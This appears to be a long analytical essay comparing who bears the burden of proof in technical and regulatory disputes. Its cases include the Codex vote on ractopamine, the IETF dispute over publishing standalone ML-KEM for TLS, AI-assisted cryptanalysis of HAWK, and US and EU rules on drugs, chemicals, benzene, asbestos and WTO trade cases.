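Under ICANN's rules, an applicant loses if it does not respond to an objection within 30 days or does not pay its share of the costs. The objector therefore bears the burden of persuasion only if the applicant responds on time and pays.

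### Drug residues in meat

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies created in 1963, sets international food standards. Its 1995 statements of principle require standards to rest on sound scientific analysis and evidence. Codex may also consider "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair practices in the food trade. Criteria added in 2001 limit these to factors that countries can accept worldwide, or across a region for a regional standard. Members that agree on the level of health protection but disagree about other considerations may decline to accept a standard without preventing its adoption.

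The hardest test of the principles was the dispute over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow faster and leaner. Codex was considering maximum limits for residues of the drug in meat. A committee of independent experts had assessed the limits and found that the residues would have no impact on human health, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. The European Union disagreed. Its food safety authority had concluded that there were too few data to propose any limit, so a risk to health could not be ruled out, according to the European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), issued after the vote. This was an undercutting objection because it challenged the evidence for the limits without asserting that the residues harmed anyone.

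The experts had already responded to one gap in their assessment. The American Institute in Taiwan (2012), in a rebuttal of the EU's position, reported that the experts had reviewed further data and saw no reason to change the limits. But they noted that their estimate of what people eat left out lung, which might need its own limit if people in China ate a lot of it. They treated the omission as a restriction on the assessment's scope and left the figures for muscle, liver, kidney and fat unchanged. A committee can often deal with a gap this way, by narrowing its claim to what the evidence supports.

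Codex normally decides by consensus, but after years of dispute over the limits, the United States called for a vote in 2011. Members agreed by 64 to 54, with 6 abstentions, to use a secret ballot, and then voted on whether to put the limits to a vote at all, according to *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012). Codex did not adopt the limits until 5 July 2012, by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions.

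The US government said in USDA's *Statement from Agriculture Secretary Vilsack on the Codex Alimentarius Commission's Adoption* (2012) that adopting the ractopamine limits affirmed the "pre-eminent role of science". The experts' assessment was evidence that the limits were safe, but the two-vote margin is weak support for the government's claim because it cannot show whether the data were sufficient. Delegations also had money at stake. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the result a big win for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada, because a Codex limit makes it easier to challenge countries that refuse the meat.

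An objection about the study's sample would be handled the same way. Suppose the main study of a drug used only healthy adults, and a country objects that people with heart disease might react to smaller doses. The objection is scientific, so Codex's principles allow it. Toxicologists usually divide the highest dose that caused no harm by a safety factor to protect sensitive people, and the experts would consider whether that factor was large enough. If they thought it was, the country would have to persuade other delegations. The principles don't establish which side should win when there is too little evidence to tell, and in the ractopamine case a bare majority decided the matter.

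### Which objections each test shuts out

| Objection | NRC contention | ICANN community objection | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrated defect** | Gets a hearing if it matters to the licence | Succeeds only if it makes material detriment likely and the other three tests are met | Counts as scientific evidence |
| **Mechanism** | Gets a hearing with facts or expert support | Fails if the harm is merely possible | Counts, but the experts may find it too weak |
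| **Record of failure in similar cases** | Gets a hearing if the objector ties it to this application | Can help to show that detriment is likely | Counts if the cases are comparable |
| **Gap in the proposer's evidence** | Gets a hearing if the gap is material | Relevant, but rarely enough alone | Counts, but a majority can adopt the standard anyway |
| **Disagreement about values** | Fails unless a legal requirement reflects the value | Community opposition counts, but only alongside likely detriment | Counts only as a legitimate factor that countries can accept worldwide |

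ICANN's test is hardest to meet when nobody has observed the harm. The objector has no defect to demonstrate and often no similar case to cite, so they may only be able to describe a mechanism or point to a gap, the two kinds of objection least able to show that harm is likely. This matters little for most domain names, whose worst effects are usually confusion or fraud, but it would be a serious problem if a body copied the test for a technology that could cause a disaster.

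All three tests also leave little room for objections based on values, which is easier to justify. A nuclear licensing board has no mandate to decide whether a country should have nuclear power, and a country that dislikes giving pigs drugs just to make them leaner should not be able to present that dislike as a toxicological objection. But a limit on risk always includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. If one delegation would tolerate a risk of one in a million and another would not, more data will not reconcile them. A test that admits only scientific objections encourages the second delegation to claim that the data are insufficient, even when it actually objects to the level of risk.

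### The defence of strict tests

There are serious arguments for strict tests. As hearings grew longer after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, NRC tightened its contention rule to prevent what it called "intervention abuses". In its 2026 proposal, NRC complained that unclear contentions force its staff, the applicant and the presiding officer to prepare for several possible meanings. It expected its whole package of changes to save $51.7 million over five years. A competitor that wants to delay a rival can also object in bad faith, because there is always another study the rival has not done. ICANN's panels may dismiss repeated objections that amount to harassment.

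Like W3C's worries about workload, these are good reasons to demand precision, set deadlines and throw out empty objections early, but much weaker reasons to demand proof that harm is likely. A precise objection to a gap is often quicker to check than a claim of harm. For the engineer's point about scanners, the committee can look up which makes the trial used, while finding out how often the system misreads scans from other makes could take months. NRC's rule shows that a body can be strict about how people object without excluding those who can't prove harm.

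Precise objections are expensive to prepare because they require experts and lawyers. Under NRC's March proposal, organisations could no longer be represented by a member who is not a lawyer, and objectors to most applications would have 45 or 60 days to file their contentions. NRC replied that non-lawyers had often misunderstood the procedure and stated their claims unclearly. That may be so, but requiring a lawyer excludes objectors with little money more reliably than it excludes weak objections, because a rich competitor acting in bad faith can hire a lawyer more easily than a small residents' group with a sound point.

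ICANN does more for objectors who lack money. It funds some objections by national governments and by the committee that represents ordinary internet users. It also has three Independent Objectors, who can object in the public interest on the morality and community grounds if at least one public comment has opposed the application. They choose their own cases and still bear the burden of proof. Most other objectors must pay a filing fee or have their objection dismissed, so a good argument may still go unheard if the objector can't afford the fee.

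The hardest problem for a lenient test is that objectors could keep pointing to gaps in the evidence forever. If the developer of the scan-reading system runs a trial of 3,000 patients, the statistician can ask for 30,000. The NRC limits this by requiring good cause, based on new and materially different information, for any contention filed after the deadline. A standards committee could do something similar by asking objectors to say in advance what evidence would satisfy them. The statistician would have to name a tolerable error rate and the size of trial needed to check it, and could not demand a lower rate or a larger trial later without a new reason.

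## The dispute over post-quantum encryption in TLS

From April 2025 the IETF argued for well over a year about whether to publish a nine-page specification for encrypting internet connections. The objectors feared a severe harm that nobody had observed and whose probability was disputed. When an IETF official asked them to name a flaw, they replied by asking why anyone should give up a safeguard that added little overhead.

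### TLS, ML-KEM and hybrid encryption

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts connections between browsers and websites, as well as much other internet traffic. Each connection opens with a handshake, a short exchange of messages that lets the two computers derive the same secret key. For years most handshakes relied on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break.

Nobody has built such a computer, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a method exists. A software update would protect new connections but not the recordings. If a hospital sends records that must stay private for 30 years, the handshake has to withstand 30 years of advances in mathematics as well as in computing.

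The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised one replacement, ML-KEM, in August 2024. One computer sends a public key, and the other uses it to encrypt a random secret that only the holder of the matching private key can recover. Its security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

A *hybrid* runs both ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange and derives the key from both, so an attacker has to break both. If someone finds an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers, the elliptic curve still protects the traffic from anyone without a quantum computer. *Standalone* ML-KEM has no such backup. Both sides accepted ML-KEM as part of a hybrid but disagreed about whether the IETF should publish a specification for using it alone.

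### The demand for a flaw

On 1 April 2025, Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, two of the three chairs of the TLS working group, asked whether the group should adopt a draft on standalone ML-KEM. The third chair, Deirdre Connolly, had written the draft and did not help judge the response. Two weeks later, Salowey and Turner declared consensus to adopt it.

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein protested that people had pointed out basic flaws in the draft, such as the missing elliptic-curve backup and the lack of an engineering reason for the option. Paul Wouters, the area director who supervised the group, replied the next day that nobody knew of a basic flaw in ML-KEM and asked Bernstein for a reference to one. He added that a preference for hybrids was not a flaw.

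Bernstein meant a flaw in the draft, but Wouters asked him for a flaw in the algorithm. In the hospital example, this is like hearing a manager report that three similar systems failed, then asking for a scan that the new one misread. Wouters also dismissed the request for an engineering reason as a condition that Bernstein had made up. IETF rules don't require a draft's supporters to show that an option is needed, but they don't require an objector to break an algorithm either.

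In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, Bernstein (2025) counted 20 people who supported adoption outright, 2 who supported it with conditions and 7 who opposed it. Wouters later counted 23 in favour, 6 against and 1 ambivalent. The two lists are nearly identical, but Wouters included Connolly as a supporter and classed one of Bernstein's seven opponents as ambivalent. On either count about three-quarters were in favour, so the dispute was over whether that amounted to consensus.

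Both conditional supporters got what they asked for. One wanted the document to be Informational, a status for IETF documents that are not standards. The other wanted a ban on reusing keys across connections, which the group later wrote into TLS itself.

### The appeals

Bernstein complained to the area directors in June 2025. Wouters refused to process the complaint, chiefly because it contained a paragraph rejecting rights that participants must grant the IETF over their contributions. Bernstein then appealed to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the body of area directors that approves IETF documents. In October the IESG (2025) denied the appeal on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the chairs were right about consensus.

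After a second appeal, the IESG decided on 31 October that this question did deserve an answer, and asked Wouters to supply it. Wouters answered the next day, agreeing with the chairs. A detailed answer had taken more than six months and came from an official who had already defended the decision.

Bernstein appealed to the IESG again in January 2026, and in April to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which hears appeals against the IESG. The IAB denied that appeal on 30 June, but noted that Wouters's first account of the adoption call "did not accurately describe the record", although a more precise one had followed. When critics began quoting the phrase, the IAB clarified that the remark concerned accuracy, not intent, and that it had not found that consensus was absent. Wouters (2026) reproduced the clarification in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*. The IAB had asked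 whether the chairs and the IESG stayed within their discretion. It is much easier to show that they did than to show that relying on ML-KEM alone is an acceptable risk.

### Three last calls

A working group holds a "last call" before it sends a document to the IESG. The first one for the ML-KEM draft ended in November 2025 without consensus. Salowey reported in December 2025 that the largest number of participants wanted to publish the draft as it stood, a significant number wanted changes, and a "small, but vocal" number wanted no document at all. The chairs sent the draft back and asked Connolly to add text on why to prefer a hybrid.

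The second last call ran from 12 to 27 February 2026. Nadim Kobeissi (2026), who has worked on formal proofs about TLS, objected that the draft gave no justification for discarding the guarantee a hybrid provides, and asked the chairs to treat this as a blocking objection. David Adrian, a supporter of the draft, answered that "Rough consensus is not veto-based". Andrew Lee, who campaigned against the draft, counted 22 people against publication and 21 in favour, and complained that the chairs never published their own count.

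Salowey (2026), in *WG Last Call*, opened the third last call on 24 June by asking whether the group should publish a document on standalone ML-KEM at all. If there was no rough consensus, the group would drop the draft. This default was unusually clear and favoured the objectors. But the chairs also asked people not to discuss the question further, because the group had been over most of the arguments several times. A last call that asks for positions without arguments is hard to tell from a vote.

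Much had changed since the first last call. The group had agreed to recommend the main hybrid and to forbid key reuse. Kobeissi's updated computer model of TLS had supported earlier findings that both ML-KEM and hybrids were secure in the protocol, and three other standards bodies had written in support of publication. Reopening the question was therefore reasonable, but it also made more work for dissenters. Bernstein (2026), in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*, had already complained that repeated calls shift burdens to dissenters by making them restate objections that nobody has resolved. Answering every call is harder for an unpaid objector than for a company that can pay someone to do it. The chairs had also placed Bernstein's messages under moderation several times, citing disruptive behaviour on the first occasion.

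A precise technical objection still led to a change in the draft. Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that in ML-KEM, one computer reveals a random value to the other. If the first computer's random number generator is weak, the other may be able to use that value to learn about the generator's later output. Nico Williams thought that an argument of this kind could by itself make a last call fail, while Viktor Dukhovni (2026) dismissed it as "FUD", or fear, uncertainty and doubt. The obvious remedy was to add a warning about the problem, and the chairs had this done, but no edit could satisfy people who thought that the document should not exist.

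On 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the numbers and the weighting method. Salowey replied that the emails were public, that no threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs "do not intend to release any further detailed analysis".

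The chairs had a good reason to look beyond the raw total. Lee had urged outsiders to take part in what Lee called a vote, and someone replying on the same mailing list complained of "knee-jerk" responses from people who had never participated. But nobody can check a fraction without knowing whom the chairs included. Resnick's account of rough consensus also requires the group to have answered Kobeissi's objection, and even an accurate fraction would not show that it had. Ivezic, a security consultant, considers the decision to publish defensible but faults the chairs for not explaining why they judged each main objection answered.

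The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) then invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August. The IESG has since approved the draft and sent it to the RFC Editor, who prepares IETF documents for publication. In early November 2026 the draft was still in the queue, waiting for its first editor.

### The "Recommended: N" label

Each TLS option has a number in a public registry, so two computers can agree on which to use. The registry's "Recommended" column contains Y, N or D (discouraged). The main hybrid has a Y, while the three versions of standalone ML-KEM have an N. The IESG approved the hybrid specification as a Proposed Standard.

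According to the definition quoted in *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), an N means that the IETF has not evaluated the item and has made no statement about its suitability. The mechanism is not necessarily flawed, "only that no consensus exists". The IETF may also agree on an N because an option has limited uses. An N is therefore closer to no statement than to a warning, which would be a D.

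The label allows the IETF to publish a specification without anyone having to show that it is safe to use. The group needs consensus only that the document should exist. Alexey Melnikov, who did the security review for the IETF-wide last call, is not a cryptographer and did not judge ML-KEM's security. He had no concerns about the document progressing because it was Informational and all its entries had an N. That is sensible if engineers read the registry, but less reassuring if a purchasing department sees only that the IETF has published a specification.

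### The case against publishing

The objectors' case has four premises:

1. Post-quantum schemes that nobody had broken have later fallen.
2. A break of ML-KEM would expose every recorded connection that relied on it alone.
3. Keeping the elliptic-curve layer costs very little.
4. Publishing the standalone option will lead more people to drop that layer.

Bernstein supports the first point with the record of the competition that produced ML-KEM. Researchers have since broken 48% of the 69 schemes that entered in 2017, and 36% of those that NIST selected for the second round. The best-known broken scheme is SIKE, which a 2019 experiment used on tens of millions of real TLS connections. Researchers broke it in 2022, and a later attack broke its larger keys in 11 seconds. The experiment had used SIKE only in a hybrid with an elliptic curve, which still protected the traffic from attackers without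 a quantum computer.

These percentages show that "nobody has broken it" has been a poor guarantee in this field, but they do not give the chance that ML-KEM will be broken. Many entrants were weaker designs, and ML-KEM won after years of public attack. SIKE also relied on a different kind of mathematics. Bernstein adds that the computation needed to attack lattices keeps falling, by more than 10 bits for one family, or a factor of over 1,000. The attacks are still far from practical.

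The second premise follows from how the handshake works, which is why this case differs from an ordinary software bug. The third is nearly as well supported. According to figures Ericsson engineer John Preuß Mattsson gave the group, the client's opening key is 1,184 bytes for the middle version of ML-KEM and 1,216 bytes for the corresponding hybrid, an increase of under 3%. Almost every device already has the elliptic-curve software. A hybrid could in theory be weaker if combining the two parts triggered a bug, but *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange* (2026), an IETF draft by Muhammad Usama Sardar, reports no concrete evidence of such a bug. It describes moving from a hybrid to standalone ML-KEM as a step backwards in security unless a quantum computer can already break elliptic curves.

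Mattsson did have a practical use for the standalone option. Some old network equipment drops connections whose first message does not fit in one packet. The smallest version of ML-KEM uses an 800-byte key, which fits. A hybrid built on it would need 832 bytes and would also fit, but the group had not standardised one. The benefit therefore came from the smaller key, not from dropping the second layer.

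Hybrid encryption adds so little overhead that it is worth keeping as a safeguard even if a break is unlikely. That supports using hybrids, but to argue against publishing the alternative, the objectors also need the fourth premise, for which they had the least evidence.

### The case for publishing

The supporters also had four premises:

1. Nobody knows of a flaw in ML-KEM.
2. The standalone option already exists, whether or not the IETF publishes the document.
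3. Other standards bodies and some customers need a stable reference for it.
4. The text recommends nothing, and the IETF recommends a hybrid.

The first is true, but it answers a claim the objectors did not make. Wouters found it odd to argue both that the internet must move urgently to post-quantum algorithms and that these might contain basic flaws. But someone unsure which layer will fail first has good reason to want both layers.

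The other three premises are stronger. The registry already lists standalone ML-KEM, and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, includes it. Both computers must switch it on, since OpenSSL enables only hybrids by default. Robert Relyea of Red Hat agreed in February 2026 that hybrids are better but had customers who wanted standalone ML-KEM anyway. Relyea wrote that publication means "If you must do this, this is how". Watson Ladd replied that a registry entry was enough for that. A registry entry may be enough for a programmer, but the bodies behind mobile networks (3GPP and O-RAN) and Wi-Fi (IEEE 802.11) wanted a published document that their own standards could cite.

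Bernstein suspects that much of the demand comes from the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the encryption rules for American military purchasing. Objectors have some grounds to distrust the agency. It promoted Dual EC, a random-number generator with a hidden backdoor, and both NIST and ISO standardised it. But ML-KEM came out of an open international competition, and distrust of the NSA as a customer is not evidence about the algorithm's security. The NSA's role matters more to the third premise, because if one powerful buyer creates most of the demand, requests from many companies are not independent judgements that the option is useful.

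The two sides agreed on more than their emails suggest. Many supporters accepted that hybrids were safer, and the objectors did not claim that ML-KEM was broken. They disagreed about whether publication would change what people use. Dukhovni, who works on OpenSSL, expected no change in its defaults. Ivezic thinks that procurement officers tend to read "RFC", the name for a published IETF document, and nothing further. Both may be right, since one means software defaults and the other means contracts. Researchers could measure the effect by counting the servers that accept standalone ML-KEM before and after publication, but servers on private networks would be hard to reach.

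Nico Williams, who had opposed adoption, thought the risk was hard to quantify and that refusing the option was excessive when some organisations would insist on it for internal use. Williams argued that once the group had adopted the draft, nobody could hold up publication to reverse that decision. That principle protects a group from endlessly rearguing a decision, but it also gives great weight to an early one, which the group made here before supporters had produced most of their evidence of demand.

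### What AI found in 2026

Three weeks after the last working group call closed, an AI system found an attack on a different post-quantum scheme, HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a U.S. standard for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

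The attack on HAWK supports the objectors' premise that a scheme with no known break can later be broken. HAWK is closer to ML-KEM than SIKE was, because it also uses lattices, but it depends on a different lattice problem and had received much less scrutiny. It is also a signature scheme, so breaking it would let an attacker forge new messages but would not expose old recordings. The attack does make the past absence of known flaws weaker evidence of security, because a model found something that human reviewers had missed. From now on, though, another year without a break will be stronger evidence than it used to be, provided that people use such models to attack ML-KEM and report failed attacks as well as successful ones.

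On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of lattice results produced by an internal model, with machine-checked proofs. One presents an attack and three support the security of some kinds of lattice system, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers want.

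A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-KEM. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption. In its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* of 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

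The November attack supports the case for hybrids less strongly than HAWK does. It needs a quantum computer, and one large enough to use such an attack on ML-KEM could almost certainly break the elliptic curve too, so a hybrid would fail along with standalone ML-KEM. The elliptic-curve layer helps against attacks that run on ordinary computers and against mistakes in ML-KEM software, and the November papers reported neither.

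Nobody can yet cite a flaw in ML-KEM, as Wouters demanded, even with the AI models of late 2026. But this was the wrong evidence to demand, because a published break would come too late to protect traffic already recorded. It would have been fairer to ask the objectors for evidence that publishing the draft would lead people to abandon hybrids, since their case depended on that claim and they had offered little support for it. The objectors were right to ask what anyone gains by dropping the second layer. The supporters showed that some customers want to drop it, but they said little about why, apart from Mattsson's point about packets and a general appeal to simplicity.

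## Proof of safety or proof of harm in regulation and trade law

The IETF had no rule about who should lose if nobody could show what publishing the standalone option would lead to. Legislatures have had to write such rules into statutes, and have done so in opposite ways. In the United States, a company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. For forty years, companies had to prove almost nothing to sell a new industrial chemical, and the government could intervene only after finding a risk.

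### Drugs

A 1938 law required American drug companies to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but a company could start selling if the agency did nothing for 60 days. When the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, FDA official Frances Oldham Kelsey did not trust its safety data and pushed for more, according to Global Health NOW. If she had not acted, the drug could have gone on sale by default. Merrell withdrew the application after it became clear in late 1961 that thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

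Congress reversed that default in 1962. Since then, a company has needed the FDA's approval before selling a drug. The company must also prove that the drug works, with what the FDA's history of the law calls "substantial evidence". That has usually meant two clinical trials comparing the drug with a placebo or another treatment.

Congress also told the FDA to review the drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. This was close to an experiment, because it applied a new burden of proof to the same products. By 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, almost a third. Doctors had prescribed many of them for decades. The FDA says that withdrawals and label changes since 1962 have affected thousands of prescription products.

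Drug trials take years, and estimates of the average cost of developing a drug, including the failures, run from under $1 billion to more than $2 billion. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an essay by critics of the agency, argues that the FDA causes more deaths than it prevents. It compares drug approvals before and after 1962, the United States with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with uses that doctors try on their own judgement. It starts from the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 finding that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half since the law changed.

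The fall in new drugs was real, but the law may not have been its only cause. Thalidomide had frightened companies as well as legislators, and some of the missing drugs would have been as useless as the 1,051. Critics often cite practolol, a heart drug that the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its British maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. It is therefore a poor example of the harm from delay, but the critics have a point, because other drugs in the same family were safe and reached American patients years late.

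### REACH

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. Its Article 5 is titled "No data, no market". Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its hazards. Larger tonnages require more data, and from ten tonnes the company must also assess whether people can use the substance safely.

REACH requires much less than drug approval does, though the two sound similar. The European Chemicals Agency checks that each registration is complete but examines the quality of only some, usually later. A company that makes five tonnes of a paint additive can sell it before any official has read the toxicity results. For most substances, then, REACH imposes only a burden of production. To restrict one of them, the authorities must still show an unacceptable risk.

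The burden of persuasion shifts to companies only for substances on a special list, which includes certain carcinogens. A company that wants to keep using a listed substance must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, although the last deadline for those already on sale did not come until 2018. Only about 60 entries are on the special list. The agency has also found important gaps in most of the registrations it has examined closely. If a company can enter the market by submitting a complete form, it has little reason to make sure the data in it are good.

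### Benzene in the workplace

American law on workplace hazards puts the burden of proof on the regulator. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted an ANSI consensus standard that limited benzene, an industrial solvent, to 10 parts per million (ppm) of air. Studies later showed that benzene caused leukaemia at much higher levels, but nobody had good data on its effects at 10 ppm.

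OSHA's policy was to presume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene to 1 ppm. The U.S. Supreme Court struck that limit down in 1980, in a case usually known as *Benzene*. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, said that OSHA had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. Congress had put the burden on industry in some other laws about toxic substances, but not in the law OSHA was enforcing.

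OSHA must show that the risk more likely than not exists, but the harm itself can be unlikely. Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might well call a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, while a chance of one in a billion plainly was not. He wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it did not have to wait for deaths before acting.

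OSHA might have met this test with the industry's figures. An industry witness testified that, on the most cautious assumptions, current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half the level that Stevens thought significant. But OSHA rejected the estimate and insisted that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely. It lost because it declined to estimate the risk, even though it had some evidence.

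The agency then did the calculations and reissued the 1 ppm limit in 1987. The American limit is still roughly the same, and *The characteristics of chronic benzene poisoning in 176 Chinese occupational population cases* gives it as 3.25 milligrams per cubic metre. The epidemiologists William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated that exposure above 1 ppm during the nine years between the two rules would eventually cause 30 to 490 leukaemia deaths. The range is wide because few employers had measured their workers' exposure.

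A regulator that must show a significant risk needs more than a suspicion, even one that every expert shares. In the 1980s OSHA considered dust in cottonseed mills. According to a brief from the U.S. Department of Justice, all the medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological activity, like the dust that harms textile workers. But OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits would reduce. It kept a requirement for medical checks on the workers, as the experts had recommended, partly to find out how large the risk was. Stevens had described such checks as a backstop that could give OSHA grounds to tighten a limit later.

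### Industrial chemicals and the asbestos ruling

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling some 62,000 existing chemicals without testing them. A company with a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making it, but did not have to test it first. If the agency took no action, production could start. The EPA could order tests, but generally only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large amounts of it were reaching people or the environment.

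The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted five. A court had struck down most of the restrictions on one of the five, asbestos.

The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 the agency issued a rule banning almost all asbestos products in stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the rule back to the agency.

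The EPA failed even though nobody seriously disputed that asbestos kills people. Under the statute, it had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection. The judges took this to mean that the agency had to start with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and work out the costs and benefits of each one before reaching a ban. The EPA had compared only two cases, no further regulation and no asbestos manufacture. On the court's reading, a regulator must prove both that a product is dangerous and that every milder remedy would be inadequate, so its work grows with the number of possible remedies.

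Some of the court's criticisms were fair. The EPA had refused to assess the materials that would replace asbestos, although some were known carcinogens. It had counted lives saved only up to 2000, then relied on later, uncounted lives to justify high costs. Its ban on asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each, far above the average of $2 million to $5 million for the whole rule. The court might have upheld a ban limited to the worst products.

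Rothschild (2024) writes that after 1991 the EPA never again used the old law to seek a ban on a chemical, and that the vast majority of chemicals have never been tested for safety. It is unclear how many people died as a result. American use of asbestos collapsed anyway, largely because of lawsuits, so carrying the EPA's estimate for 1989 forward would overstate the deaths.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA must now reach a finding on every new chemical before a company can make it, which reverses the default. Congress also made it easier for the agency to order tests and removed the "least burdensome" requirement. But for a chemical already on sale, the agency must still find an unreasonable risk before it can act.

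This proof takes time even under the more favorable law. The EPA's first plan for evaluating asbestos left out "legacy" uses, such as old insulation still in buildings. A federal court ruled against this exclusion in 2019, so the agency had to plan a supplementary evaluation (EPA, 2021). In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, and opponents challenged that rule in the Fifth Circuit too. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the EPA had also been slow with new chemicals, finishing fewer than one in ten reviews within the 90 days.

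### What the burden does to the evidence

| Regime | If nobody proves anything | What someone must show | Results | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US drugs since 1962** | The drug stays off the market | The company shows safety and "substantial evidence" that the drug works | Almost a third of the older products reviewed by 1984 judged ineffective | Years of trials; some useful drugs arrive late |
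| **REACH** | Without data, no sale | The company supplies data; authorities must show unacceptable risk to restrict most substances | More than 20,000 substances registered | Eleven years to register existing substances; many weak dossiers |
| **US workplace limits after *Benzene*** | The old limit stays | OSHA shows that a significant risk is more likely than not | Benzene limit cut to 1 ppm in 1987 | Nine years' delay; an estimated 30 to 490 deaths |
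| **US chemicals, 1976–2016** | The chemical stays on sale | The EPA shows unreasonable risk and that milder measures would fail | Tests on fewer than 200 chemicals and five restricted by 2005 | Most chemicals untested; ten years' work on asbestos largely wasted |
| **US chemicals since 2016** | New chemicals wait; existing ones stay on sale | The EPA makes a finding on each new chemical, and shows unreasonable risk for existing ones | Chrysotile asbestos banned in 2024 | Most reviews of new chemicals late |

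The clearest difference is in how much anyone learns about a product's safety. When the regulator bears the whole burden of proof, the companies best placed to test their products have a financial reason not to. Under the 1976 law, a company gained nothing from a good test result, and a bad one gave the EPA the evidence it needed to restrict the chemical. Under REACH and American drug law, a company cannot sell its product until it has done at least some of the work of showing that it is safe.

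Drug approval is still not the right model for everything. A patented drug can earn back the cost of large trials, but a cheap solvent cannot. The FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, and no agency could examine tens of thousands of chemicals as thoroughly. Keeping a new product off the market is also much easier than removing one that factories already depend on, which is why both American and European law treated existing chemicals more leniently at first.

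The two kinds of mistake also differ in how visible they are. Thalidomide's victims could be identified, but a patient who died because a heart drug arrived three years late looked like any other patient who died of heart disease. Most of the workers whom benzene killed likewise looked like other people with leukaemia. A drug regulator that responds to public blame will therefore be too slow to approve drugs, and a chemical regulator that does the same may be too slow to restrict chemicals.

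### When a standard carries a presumption

National regulators can choose who must prove what, but trade law limits how they treat imports. The World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, presumes that a national measure is lawful if it conforms to an international standard, such as a Codex limit. A country may adopt a stricter measure, but must base it on a risk assessment.

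The EU (then the European Communities) banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained. The panel that first heard the dispute held that the EU had to justify the ban because it did not follow the Codex standards. The WTO's Appellate Body reversed this in its 1998 report on *EC–Hormones*. It held that the complaining country must first make a *prima facie* case, meaning one strong enough to win if unanswered, before the defending country has to respond. It also held that a country does not take on a special burden of proof as a penalty for departing from an international standard.

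The EU won that argument but lost the case because none of its studies amounted to a risk assessment that supported the ban. What a party has to prove can matter more than which party has to prove it, because a complainant can fairly easily show that a risk assessment is missing but would find it much harder to show that meat is safe.

The ruling on MGA, one of the six hormones, is an example of how the rule works when the evidence is private. The panel's experts knew of no published study of its safety, and one had seen only proprietary data, which he did not use. The complaining governments declined to hand over such data, saying it was confidential. The EU still lost on MGA because it had no risk assessment.

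The Appellate Body faced the problem of access more directly in *EC–Sardines*, in 2002. An EU regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*. Peru caught a different species, which a Codex standard allowed sellers to call sardines if they added a qualifier, such as a country's name. Under a second WTO agreement, on technical regulations, a government must use the international standard as a basis for its rules unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aims.

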